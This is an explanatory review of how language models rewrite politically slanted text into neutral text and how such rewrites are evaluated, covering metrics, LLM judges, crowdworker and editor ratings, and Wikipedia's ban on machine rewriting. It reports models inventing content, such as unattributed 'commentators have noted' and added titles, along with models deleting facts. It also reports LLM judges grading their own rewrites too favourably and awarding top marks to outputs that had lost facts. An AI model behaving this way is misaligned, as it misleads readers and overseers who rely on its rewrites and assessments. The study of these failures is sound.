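| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in bias | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Preservation of meaning (out of 5) | 4.09 | 4.18 |
| Share of biased words found | 85% | 71% |
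| Fabricated content | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Recognising unbiased text, mean (out of 5) | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Recognising unbiased text, median | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The smaller model found more of the biased words but was more likely to report bias where there was none. The last two rows are the most relevant to neutral text. On the project's leaderboard, the Vector Institute explains that a score of 5 means the model recognised a text as unbiased and left it unchanged, and a 2 means it labelled the text as biased. If every text received one of these two scores, the means would imply that Qwen3.5-4B wrongly flagged about 52 per cent of the unbiased texts and Qwen3-8B about 28 per cent.

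The leaderboard compares ten versions of the tool, six of which have a median of 2.0. The paper's 8B model appears to be the one listed as "Legacy", because the scores match. It still leads on reducing bias, but some newer versions are better at finding biased words. An experimental version with preference training did worst at recognising unbiased text, with a mean of 2.0, and almost a fifth of its outputs were not in the format the software needs. It was trained with ORPO rather than DPO, but the result again suggests that preference training can make a rewriter worse.

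Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026, is the newest rewriting model in these tests and is far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. Stronger models may well make fewer of these mistakes. Radwan and colleagues recommend using their tool to assist human reviewers and warn that small models can miss subtle framing.

The Vector Institute's demonstration shows why review is necessary. The input says that a senator's "reckless tax scheme will devastate working families" and that everyone knows the opposition always gives in at the last minute. The neutral version says the plan will "significantly affect" these families, without indicating whether the effect is good or bad. It also says "commentators have noted" that the opposition habitually changes its position late in negotiations, although the input mentions no commentators.

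## Do automatic scores measure neutrality and kept information?

Rewriting models produce far more text than people can check, so developers mostly compare them by automatic scores. A good score would fall both when a rewrite keeps the slant and when it loses or invents a fact. Most common scores respond to only one of these faults, and some mainly measure how closely the wording matches one editor's choices.

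### Four rewrites of one sentence

Suppose a newspaper prints "The minister resigned on Monday after shamefully hiding a report on flood damage." An editor changes this to "The minister resigned on Monday after withholding a report on flood damage", which becomes the reference text. Four rewriters then produce these versions:

- **Copy:** the original sentence, unchanged.
- **Deletion:** "The minister resigned on Monday."
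- **Vague:** "The minister left office following questions about a document."
- **Careful:** "The minister resigned on Monday after holding back a report on flood damage."

Only the careful version does what the task requires. The ROUGE-L and exact-match results in the table are calculated, while the other columns show expected results.

| Rewrite | ROUGE-L | Exact match | Embedding similarity to source | Neutrality classifier | LLM judge that reads both sentences |
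|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.88 | No | Highest | Biased | Low, slant remains |
| Careful | 0.88 | No | High | Neutral | Highest |
| Deletion | 0.59 | No | Lower | Neutral | Low, reason missing |
| Vague | 0.29 | No | Lower | Neutral | Low, details missing |

Word overlap gives the copy and the careful version the same score. Where the reference has "withholding", the copy has "shamefully hiding" and the careful version has "holding back", so each has two words that don't match. BLEU also gives both about 67 out of 100. Exact match gives all four versions zero, so it doesn't distinguish a good rewrite from an unchanged sentence either.

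Embedding similarity to the source ranks the copy first by definition. Comparing with the reference would help only a little, because "hiding" and "withholding" are close in meaning. The neutrality classifier rejects the copy but accepts the other three, since it never compares a rewrite with its source. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade the rewrite, could rank the careful version first, but only if its prompt covers facts as well as slant and the model detects what is missing.

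### A benchmark on which copying scores 91

The copying problem is severe on the single-word Wikipedia pairs, because the editor left almost the whole sentence unchanged. Pryzant and colleagues found that an unchanged copy of the source scores 91.33 BLEU, while their best system, CONCURRENT, scores 93.94. A perfect match scores 100, so only 8.67 points separate copying the source from reproducing every edit, and CONCURRENT gains 30 per cent of them.

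Several systems had lower BLEU scores than the unchanged copy. One was a general translation model, which scored 86.40. Human raters thought it removed about as much bias as MODULAR and changed the meaning slightly less, though its sentences were less fluent. A program that always deleted the word it rated most likely to be biased scored higher, at 92.43, although raters thought it removed less bias than the translation model and changed the meaning more.

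The researchers also correlated the two automatic measures with the human ratings.

| Measure | Fluency | Bias | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Exact match | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The original caption describes these figures both as Spearman correlations and as $R^2$, which is a squared correlation. If they are squared, the correlation between BLEU and meaning would be 0.40 instead of 0.16, but BLEU would still agree with human judgements least on meaning. Researchers nevertheless often report BLEU as evidence that a rewriter has kept the content. Pryzant and colleagues concluded that neither measure can replace human judgement.

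*AutoJourn* reports BLEU scores of 0.92 to 0.93 as evidence that its rewrites preserve content. Most of its test sentences seem to come from the same Wikipedia corpus, so copying the input sentences unchanged might have scored nearly as well. The paper doesn't give a score for unchanged copies.

A higher BLEU score can also mean that a model has learned to edit less. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *TSM-Bench*, tested GPT-4o mini on neutralising Wikipedia sentences. Adding four examples to the prompt raised its BLEU score from 0.35 to 0.56, but the share of rewrites that a classifier accepted as neutral barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89. Wikipedia editors had deleted only 14 per cent of the words and added 7 per cent, and the examples apparently taught the model to make similarly small changes.

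### Similarity scores and planted errors

Embedding measures accept synonyms, but they count replacing a loaded word with a neutral one as a difference, and their scores may barely change when a name or number is wrong. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) tested how much this matters for style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content. Neutralising is a form of style transfer, but they did not test political text.

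On the output of ordinary systems, the similarity measures correlated quite well with human ratings of how much content a rewrite kept. The researchers suspected that this was partly an artefact of the data. If weak systems produce most of the rewrites, those that differ greatly from the source are often bad.

They therefore built a test set of 500 rewrites with two versions of each source sentence. One version kept the content but changed the wording a lot, while the other stayed close to the original but contained a deliberate error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the version with the error had the Chinese president enjoying lunches with "the Brazilian first lady".

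| Comparison of source and rewrite | Ordinary system output | Test set with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Embedding similarity (cosine) | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (word-by-word embeddings) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Question answering (QuestEval) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The similarity measures were bound to do badly on this test set because it deliberately breaks the usual link between similar wording and kept content. But neutral rewriting often breaks the same link. A rewrite of a very slanted sentence may change half the words and be good, or change only "12" to "20" and be bad. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) also found that language models and combinations of measures can track human ratings better than the established measures.

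Pauli and colleagues argue that a content measure has to take the requested change of style into account. They propose one that uses a small language model to calculate how probable each word of the rewrite is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For a rewrite of $n$ words, the score is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\max\left(p_i^{\text{style}},\ p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\ p_i^{\text{repeat}}\right).$$

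A word that is improbable under all three instructions, such as "first" in "first lady", lowers the score. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the measure reached a correlation of 0.57 on the planted errors. On neutralised text, it would probably detect additions better than omissions, because the formula averages over the words that are present. A rewrite such as "The minister resigned on Monday" contains no improbable words, even if it leaves out information from the original.

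### Neutral and nearly empty

Maggini and colleagues compared automatic scores with expert ratings for their 11 large language models. Embedding similarity to the reference correlated most strongly with the expert ratings, at 0.84. The neutrality rate, as measured by a classifier, had a correlation of 0.70, but only 0.35 when they compared the models' ranks.

Eleven models are very few, and one of them was broken. Phi3.5-Mini wrote nonsense and came last on nearly every measure, which pushes all the correlations up. Maggini and colleagues write that they excluded it, but the model averages they published give the reported correlations only if it is included. The table shows what happens without it, and then without the next-lowest-rated model, Apertus-70B. (The paper doesn't list similarity to the reference for each model, so the 0.84 can't be recalculated.)

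| Measure | As reported | Without Phi3.5-Mini | Without Apertus-70B as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Embedding similarity to source | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Neutrality rate | 0.70 | −0.11 | 0.37 |

The overlap measures can evidently identify a model that has broken down. Among the other nine, BLEU scores barely predict which ones the experts preferred. Removing one model changes the correlation for the neutrality rate from −0.11 to 0.37, so neither figure is strong evidence.

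The classifier also failed to penalise over-neutralisation. It gave Apertus-70B a neutrality rate of 0.99, while the experts rated the model 1.64 out of 5. Because the classifier reads only the output, it would count each copy of Apertus-70B's repeated paragraph as another success.

Maggini and colleagues recommend using BLEU and neutrality together. They report that models with a BLEU above 10 and a neutrality rate above 0.90 consistently get at least 3 out of 5 from the experts. However, Qwen2.5-3B meets both conditions in their own results and was rated 2.84. The rule would also exclude Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B, the two models the experts rated highest, because their wording differed too much from the reference.

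Some classifiers are also inaccurate. Quaremba and colleagues trained one on English Wikipedia paragraphs and found it only slightly better than chance at telling biased from neutral text. Yet it classified 95 to 99 per cent of the paragraphs GPT-4o mini rewrote as neutral. It may label nearly all text neutral, or it may respond to some feature of machine-written prose. Either way, the high pass rate is not evidence that the rewriting removed the bias.

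### When the detector also grades the rewrite

The 82 to 85 per cent reduction in bias that *AutoJourn* reports comes from the same detector that chooses the sentences to rewrite. If $b(X)$ is the detector's probability that sentence $X$ is biased, and $Y$ is the rewrite, the reduction is

$$\frac{b(X)-b(Y)}{b(X)}.$$

A reduction of 85 per cent would take a sentence from 0.87 to 0.13. Such a drop shows that the rewriter removes what the detector responds to. But if the detector responds to the word "contentious" and misses a one-sided choice of facts, the rewriter can score very well by deleting that word and keeping the same facts. Choosing sentences for their high scores, as in Daftary's test, can also exaggerate the reduction, because some of those scores are too high by mistake.

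The system's fallback to a GPT model can raise the figure further. The GPT model may well write better sentences, but if the same detector both selects rewrites for a retry and scores the results, the score would rise even if the detector accepted rewrites at random. With an 80 per cent chance of acceptance each time, retrying each rejected rewrite once would lift the share accepted to 96 per cent.

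A fairer test would use a classifier trained on different data and human raters who don't know which version is the rewrite. The *AutoJourn* paper includes no human ratings of the neutralised sentences. The arousal score has a related weakness when developers train and score a system on texts from the same centre outlets.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is the most promising automatic measure because it can read the source and the rewrite together and explain its grade. Its results depend heavily on the model and its instructions. Maggini and colleagues used GPT-4o mini alongside their experts and found two kinds of error.

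When labelling rewrites as neutral or partisan, GPT-4o mini too often chose partisan for texts about COVID, immigration and climate change. Maggini and colleagues think its safety training makes it react to certain words instead of to the framing. On Qwen's rewrites, its agreement with the two experts was 0.45 and 0.30 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.69. Labelling too many texts on these topics as partisan could reward over-neutralisation, because a faithful rewrite of a report on immigration has to mention immigration and a vague one may not.

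GPT-4o mini was too lenient when it rated outputs from 1 to 5. It mostly gave scores of 3 to 5, while the experts gave 1s and 2s to outputs with leftover slant, changed meaning or invented content. Its kappa with a human rater was better here than in the other task, at 0.69, which is usually considered substantial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was only 0.51, probably in part because a consistently more generous rater lowers alpha more than kappa. Since GPT-4o mini was too strict in the other task, no single correction would fix its scores in both.

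It is also a small model from 2024. The best recent evidence for LLM judges comes from *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, in which Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) built a judge for chatbot answers about the news. They interviewed senior experts, turned their reasoning into written standards and had other experts label answers by those standards. They then adjusted the judge until it reproduced the labels. On 159 new answers, the judge reached an F1 of 0.86 and disagreed with the experts' final verdict in about one case in seven.

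Their standards could be useful for rewriting because they don't treat saying little as neutral. Under them, a judge should fail an answer that refuses to present a viewpoint the user asked for, or one that treats strong and weak evidence as equal. They also cover uneven attribution. But this judge was described for grading answers, and nobody has yet shown that it can check whether a rewrite kept each fact of its source.

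A more capable model doesn't necessarily remove the need for such standards. Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own criteria for judging an answer's sources. Agreement with the experts on which sources were bad, measured by kappa, was 0.03 for Claude Code and 0.30 for Codex, compared with 0.79 for the judge built on expert standards. Goldfarb and colleagues did not run this comparison for neutrality.

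Other tests from 2026 concern political stance or lean. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), LLM judges agreed with each other about as well as people did on 200 texts, with an average correlation of 0.79 for the judges and 0.77 for the people, but this doesn't show that the judges agreed with the people. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the two directly and found a correlation of 0.63 between the average of three LLM judges and the average of three people. The 100 texts came from the condition in which the judges agreed least, so the figure may be lower than usual.

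*PoliticsBench* (2026) shows how several judges can share an error. Its three judges, from different companies, agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, they gave a left-leaning control text an average of 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3, and one written to be balanced 15.5. The three judges' scores for the balanced text were close together. There was only one such text, and it may itself have leaned slightly left. But if the judges were wrong, a developer who tuned a rewriter to score zero would push its output to the right.

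Researchers can take some precautions when a model does the grading. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used a judge from a company whose models it was not testing, repeated the grading with a second judge, and had two people grade 50 pairs of responses without seeing the judges' scores. By contrast, *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a single model to grade both the neutrality and the factual accuracy of summaries, and left expert evaluation to future work. Self-grading is a problem for rewriters too. In the crime-news study, GPT-4o mini rated its own rewrites much more favourably than people did.

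### How far people agree

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the standard, but raters don't always agree. Among the crowdworkers Pryzant and colleagues recruited, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65 for fluency, 0.51 for bias and 0.33 for change in meaning. An automatic score can't track ratings closely if they are mostly noise, so the low correlation between BLEU and ratings of meaning change is partly due to disagreement among raters.

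Trained experts can agree much more closely. Maggini and colleagues report alphas of 0.82 for neutrality and 0.86 for preservation of meaning when two experts rated the first 150 paragraphs. The experts had studied guidelines, practised together and discussed difficult cases. This shows people can learn to apply a common standard, but two other experts might have settled on a different one.

Even these two agreed less when they rated the finished models. Their kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.76 across the models with usable output, and it was lowest for Gemma3-27B, the model they rated highest. Raters may disagree more once the obvious failures are gone, which would make evaluation harder as rewriters improve.

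The question raters are asked matters as well as their training. Pryzant and colleagues used one scale for both lost facts and lost attitude. Pauli and colleagues asked about content and style separately, and their crowdworkers reached an alpha of 0.77 for content. The planted errors in that study were probably easier to spot than the subtle changes in a typical neutral rewrite, but asking separate questions would be an easy improvement.

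### Checking one fact at a time

A more direct way to measure kept information is to split the source and the rewrite into atomic facts, the smallest claims that can be true or false separately. If $F(X)$ is the set of facts in the source and $F(Y)$ the set in the rewrite, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|F(X)\cap F(Y)|}{|F(X)|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|F(X)\cap F(Y)|}{|F(Y)|}.$$

Low recall means the rewrite lost facts, and low precision means it added some. The sentence about the minister contains roughly five facts: the minister resigned, the resignation was on Monday, the minister held back a report, the report was about flood damage, and the resignation came after the report was held back. The copy and the careful version keep all five. The deletion keeps two, so it has a recall of 0.4 but perfect precision. The vague version keeps only the resignation and adds questions that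 the source doesn't mention. Recall and precision, combined with a neutrality check that rejects the copy, would leave only the careful version.

Entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence must be true if another is, could automate the two-way test that defines a sentence union. Checking only that the source entails the rewrite would allow the deletion, so the test must also check that the rewrite entails the source, which would catch the missing reason. As with unions, the test has to leave out the slant, because the careful version doesn't entail "shamefully".

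Question-answering measures, such as the FeQA score for news summaries, can reveal differences that similarity scores miss. When Quaremba and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write new Wikipedia paragraphs with and without web sources, BERTScore was 0.88 for both, while a question-answering measure gave 0.38 with sources and 0.25 without. But QuestEval, also a question-answering measure, reached only 0.21 on the planted errors, far below a prompted Llama 3. Bad questions and misread answers can cause such measures to miss errors.

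Radwan and colleagues already score invented content separately from bias reduction for UnBias-Plus, though the same LLM judge grades both. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to extract and verify individual claims, but they consider this harder than judging neutrality and have not yet published a validation.

A fact-level check still requires judging which loaded words state facts. If the minister had locked the report in a drawer and denied that it existed, "hiding" would be a fact, and both the reference and the careful version would have left it out.

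## Machine rewrites compared with those of professional and Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia and newspaper editors routinely decide whether a word like "hiding" states a fact or adds a slant, so machine rewrites can also be judged against their practice. *Seeing Like an AI*, a 2024 preprint from the University of Michigan that appeared at the ICWSM conference in 2026, compared large language models with Wikipedia editors. In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024) had news editors grade rewrites by four models. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the disagreements between editors, models and ordinary readers are more likely to last.

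### Telling biased text from neutral text

The Michigan researchers first tested whether models could recognise bias. They took 300 texts from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, half of them biased originals and half editors' corrected versions. GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium labelled each text as biased or neutral. Each prompt contained either a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's full policy, or the policy with a description of the kinds of biased wording in the corpus. The researchers tested each version with and without ten labelled examples on the same topic.

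The models were right 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best combination, GPT-4 with the full policy and no examples, reached about 63 per cent. For each model, the differences between prompts were small enough to be due to chance. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help either.

The models also erred in different directions. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83 per cent of the texts as biased without examples and still labelled 59 per cent as biased with them. Mistral-Medium chose "neutral" too often, while GPT-4's errors were balanced. In a detect-and-rewrite pipeline, ChatGPT 3.5 would have sent a lot of neutral text to the rewriter, and Mistral-Medium would have left more biased text unchanged.

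The models did best when a text contained an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant" in a description of a novel. But such words also led them to make mistakes when the text attributed the word to someone else. One neutral sentence reported that an advertisement had called Obama a "hypocrite" for not supporting armed guards in schools. GPT-4 labelled this as an opinion stated as fact, although the sentence attributed the opinion to the advertisement. A rewriter that acted on this label might delete the advertisement's main claim.

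Mislabelled data cannot explain most of the failures. Zhong and colleagues found that 17 per cent of the original sentences were unbiased, but even at that rate a perfect detector would score about 91 per cent on a balanced sample. The "neutral" labels are less reliable, because an editor who fixes one word may leave other slanted words in place. Editors could also read the whole article, while the models saw only the extract.

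### How much GPT-4 changed

In the rewriting test, GPT-4 revised 200 texts that editors had identified as biased. It revised each text in two ways, once directly and once after writing a critique of it. The researchers ran both methods with and without an instruction to change only what was necessary, which produced 800 rewrites.

They then compared the words that GPT-4 removed with those that the Wikipedia editor removed. Recall, the share of the editor's removals that GPT-4 also made, averaged 0.79. Precision, the share of GPT-4's removals that the editor also made, averaged only 0.37, because GPT-4 removed many other words too. Both measures ignore common words such as "the". On average, editors removed 2.4 words and added 1.4, whereas GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0.

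A model can achieve high recall just by changing many words, since a rewrite with entirely new wording would score 1. But this explains only part of GPT-4's result. If a sentence has 16 words that count towards the score, removing six at random would catch about 38 per cent of the editor's removals, roughly half the share GPT-4 caught.

| Method | Told to change only what was necessary | Precision | Recall | BLEU against the editor's version |
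|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then revise | No | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Critique, then revise | Yes | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Revise directly | No | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Revise directly | Yes | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The instruction made GPT-4 more restrained but also caused it to miss more of the words that editors had objected to. Even in the last row, the editor had kept more than half of the words GPT-4 removed.

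Precision counts every departure from the editor's wording as a mistake, but some departures were improvements. One text said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which makes the claim stronger. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another. "Claims to treat" is probably better than the editor's wording because it doesn't imply that the treatment works. "Provides services" also avoids that implication, but it omits that the clinic offers to treat anything.

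The researchers also credit GPT-4 with removing "gimmick", which the editor had kept, from a text about a wrestler. This example is less convincing because "gimmick" is the ordinary term in professional wrestling for a performer's persona, so an editor who knew the subject had a good reason to keep it.

Other changes had little to do with neutrality. In one text, the editor only deleted "unfortunately", while both GPT-4 methods also changed grammar and style. In another, the editor and the direct method both removed the word "noted" from a description of a photographer, but the critique method replaced it with a longer phrase that was just as flattering.

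### What crowdworkers preferred

The researchers next asked 147 people in the United States to compare the two kinds of rewrite. Each person judged ten comparisons, drawn from 44 original texts. They saw the original, the editor's version and one of GPT-4's versions, with the changes marked but no indication of who wrote each version. All the GPT-4 versions came from prompts that told it to change only what was necessary, so the results do not cover its heavier rewrites.

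| Judgement | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, critique first | Wikipedia editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More neutral than the editor's version | 70% | 69% | – |
| More fluent than the editor's version | 65% | 57% | – |
| Adds information | 27% | 34% | 28% |
| Removes information | 41% | 42% | 40% |

The last two questions told participants to disregard changes that made the text more neutral. In a follow-up pilot, people could call the two versions equally neutral. They did so in 21 per cent of cases, but the gap in GPT-4's favour remained.

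The crowd therefore preferred rewrites that broke the editors' norm of minimal change. Comparisons like this one overstate how strictly editors follow that norm, because the corpus leaves out their heavier revisions. Still, editors have practical reasons to change little, since someone has to check new wording against the article's sources, and existing wording may be a hard-won compromise. *Seeing Like an AI* mentions the article on clean coal technology, where 39 facts went through 142 rewrites in three years. Extensive machine edits could undo such compromises, and the researchers worry that volunteers would feel they had lost control of their text.

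### Improvement or unseen loss

The crowd may have preferred GPT-4's versions because they were in fact more neutral. Participants didn't know who had written which version, and GPT-4 sometimes removed slanted words that the editor had missed. Better fluency alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the direct method had a larger advantage in fluency than the critique method (65 and 57 per cent), but the two did equally well on neutrality.

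The other explanation is that participants noticed the calmer tone but could not see what was missing. Without the article or its sources, they could not tell whether "claims to treat" was fair or whether a deleted detail mattered. Marking the changes may also have made the more heavily edited version look more thorough.

The similar figures for removed information seem to count against this second explanation, but participants agreed very little on whether information had been removed. On average, 66 per cent sided with the majority. About 17 people judged each comparison, and groups of that size answering at random would average a little over 60 per cent. Participants' answers on added information were also unstable. They said the editors' versions added information in 33 per cent of cases when shown next to a critique-first rewrite, but in 23 per cent when shown next to a direct one.

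The researchers checked some outputs themselves and found unnecessary words but no new facts. This gives some reassurance that the rewrites didn't add facts, but not that they kept all the original ones. The experiment is good evidence that readers found GPT-4's wording more neutral, but weak evidence that the rewrites preserved the facts.

### Showing a model how little to change

Later benchmarks suggest that models can learn to make changes as small as the editors' more easily from examples than from rules. In Quaremba and colleagues' test of GPT-4o mini, examples in the prompt led to smaller edits and so to higher BLEU scores against the editors' versions. The table shows how much the policy and the examples each contributed in three languages.

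| Prompt | English | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| With the policy | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| With the policy and one example | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| With the policy and five examples | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The policy made almost no difference to these scores, while a single example produced most of the gain in English. The prompts also limited each output to the length of the editor's version, a hint the model would not have in normal use, where no corrected version exists.

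*TSM-Bench* used the prompt with five examples to generate rewrites from six models, then tested whether software could tell them from editors' versions. Detectors trained for the task were right 65 per cent of the time for single sentences, compared with about 80 per cent for English paragraphs and 91 per cent for article summaries. Evidently, a model that makes a small edit to a human sentence leaves few signs of its work. A wrong one-word replacement would be just as hard to detect, so these results don't show that the edits were correct.

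### Wikipedia's ban on machine rewriting

English Wikipedia now forbids most uses of a neutralising rewriter on its articles. Its guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, so editors may not have a model neutralise another editor's sentence. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that editors accepted the rule on 20 March 2026. The earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

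The guideline makes an exception for editors who want suggestions on their own writing, provided that they review them and the model adds no content. It first allowed "refinements", but by 27 March the wording in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) was "basic copyedits", which may not cover a change of tone. The stated concern is that models do more than an editor asks and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. GPT-4's low precision shows how this could happen. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May 2026, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

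### How news editors graded the models

A newspaper editor has to protect the author's voice as well as the facts. Schlicht and colleagues included both in a grading scheme, which they developed while building BiasBlocker, a prototype editing tool. The BiasBlocker team brought together editors and technologists from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, ABC News in Australia and ARIJ, a network of Arab investigative journalists. After trying out ChatGPT, the editors settled on five criteria, each with a grade from 1 to 3:

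- **Correcting bias:** 3 for an unbiased text, 1 for a highly biased one.
- **Preserving information:** 3 if the facts are still there, 2 if some are missing, 1 if they are completely missing.
- **Preserving context:** 3 if the meaning is the same, 1 if it has changed completely.
- **Fluency:** 3 for correct grammar, 1 for many errors.
- **Preserving the author's style:** 3 if the model made only necessary changes, 1 if it made unnecessary ones and altered the style.

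This scheme separates the loss of facts from the loss of slant, whereas Pryzant and colleagues used a single scale for changes in meaning. The last criterion is a version of the minimal-change norm. The editors considered it especially important for opinion pieces and analysis, and feared that heavy rewriting would discourage less experienced writers.

The test used 50 biased sentences from BABE, a collection of news sentences also used to test UnBias-Plus. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 (70-billion-parameter chat version) rewrote them from a prompt, as did a T5 model the researchers had fine-tuned on the Wikipedia pairs. Two news editors split the grading of the 200 outputs, checked facts where necessary, reviewed each other's grades and discussed disagreements. The table shows how often each model received the top grade.

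| Criterion | T5, fine-tuned | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting bias | 34% | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| Preserving information | 78% | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| Preserving context | 82% | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Fluency | 46% | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Preserving the author's style | 78% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

The prompted models removed much more bias than T5 but lost far more information. With only 50 sentences, each percentage is uncertain by up to 14 points, so it is doubtful which of the three prompted models kept the most information. The gap between them and T5 is at least 40 points, which is too large to be chance.

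Schlicht and colleagues do not report how many rewrites received the top grade for both bias and information, but limits can be calculated from the table. ChatGPT received the top grade for bias in 84 per cent of cases and for information in 38 per cent, so it received both in between 22 and 38 per cent. The range for T5 is 12 to 34 per cent. The figure is at most 24 per cent for GPT-4 and 16 per cent for Llama 2. T5, the small fine-tuned model, may therefore have matched or beaten the other three on the two criteria combined.

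The prompt probably encouraged heavy editing, because it included an instruction to remove "any subjective language" without changing the meaning but no instruction to leave the rest alone. GPT-4 weakened a remark that carrying a firearm gives a person "the ultimate power of force", changing the phrase to "a significant level of potential force", although the original was not biased against anyone. Models also cut words that merely sounded confrontational or impolite.

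GPT-4 also rewrote a sentence about state and local officials who had "blind-sided" the Trump administration by agreeing to accept refugees. It kept the officials' decision but removed the loaded word "blind-sided" and, with it, the fact that the decision had surprised the administration.

Llama 2 made a different kind of mistake when it changed "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens". The title was correct but did not appear in the source, and the researchers suspect that the model memorised it during training. An editor would have to look up every such addition, because a false one would look just as plausible.

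The news editors found missing facts in 62 to 84 per cent of the prompted models' rewrites, while the Michigan crowdworkers saw information removed in about 41 per cent of GPT-4's. Differences in the texts and instructions may explain some of this gap, but the crowdworkers' more limited checking probably contributed too. They typically finished the training and all ten comparisons in 19 minutes, and they had no sources to consult.

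Schlicht and colleagues did not include human rewrites, so it is unclear how well a professional's version would have scored. This matters because Pryzant and colleagues' raters thought Wikipedia editors changed the meaning more than the models did. However, experts often want to correct machine drafts, as they did for Maggini and colleagues' Italian corpus.

Schlicht and colleagues also asked the three prompted models to grade the rewrites by the same five criteria. Their agreement with the news editors was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa between −0.05 and 0.20. A low kappa means little for grammar, because a grader that gives every text the same mark gets a kappa of 0 however often it is right. The low agreement on information, between −0.01 and 0.03, is more serious, because the models tended to give top marks for preserving the facts, including to rewrites in which the editors had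 found facts missing.

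## Facts lost, framing left in place and slant added

The news editors' grades measure how often rewrites lost information, but not how they lost it. A rewrite can also keep the original slant or add a new one, and readers who see only the rewritten sentence may not notice any of these problems.

### Removing an attitude and removing a fact

The 2019 models usually changed one word at a time, so it is easy to see what a rewrite lost. In a sentence about a man's "exploitation of leased labor", one of Pryzant and colleagues' models replaced "exploitation" with "actions", where the Wikipedia editor had written "use". The table's other rows come from a test in which the researchers chose which word MODULAR should change.

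| Original | Rewrite | Attitude removed | Fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| His exploitation of leased labor | His actions of leased labor | Condemnation | He used the labour |
| The Lapa massacre | The Lapa incident | Horror | People died |
| The assassination of Carlos Marighella | The killing of Carlos Marighella | Some condemnation | The killing was planned |
| Amid Russia scandal | Amid Russia | Suggestion of disgrace | There was a controversy |
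| Desperately searches for a new focus | Searches for a new focus | Mockery | None that a reader could check |

Many loaded words combine a description with a judgement. "Exploitation" means that the man used people's labour and that this was unfair. The editor's "use" keeps the description, but "actions" loses both. We can tell whether an edit removes facts or only judgement by comparing what a reader could learn from each version. If "desperately" is cut from the headline, readers still learn that Paul Ryan, a Republican politician, was looking for a new focus. Replacing "massacre" with "incident" removes the fact that people died.

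"Scandal" is harder to replace. "Investigation" or "allegations" might be accurate, but the headline doesn't contain enough information to choose between them, so a model that picked one could add a false detail. Deleting the word avoids that risk but leaves "amid Russia", which means almost nothing. If no safe replacement exists, keeping "scandal" and flagging it for an editor is probably better.

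Vague words such as "incident" and "actions" are tempting replacements because they fit nearly any sentence.

Large models also drop specifics when a prompt asks for fairness. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, studied 13 open models that summarised groups of left, centre and right articles on the same event. They gave four prompts meant to reduce bias to a medium-sized model from each of three families. In all three families, these prompts produced summaries that mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations in the articles than a plain request did. Rewriters may lose fewer names, because a summary has to leave things out and a rewritten sentence usually doesn't. But compression alone doesn't explain the difference between prompts, since the plain request also produced summaries.

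A hedge makes a claim less certain without removing its content. In another pair from the Wikipedia data, an editor sensibly changed "proves terrorism is still here" to "may prove terrorism is still here", because the original presented an interpretation as proven. But if a court has established that a company dumped waste in a river, writing that it "may have" done so misleads readers just as an exaggeration would.

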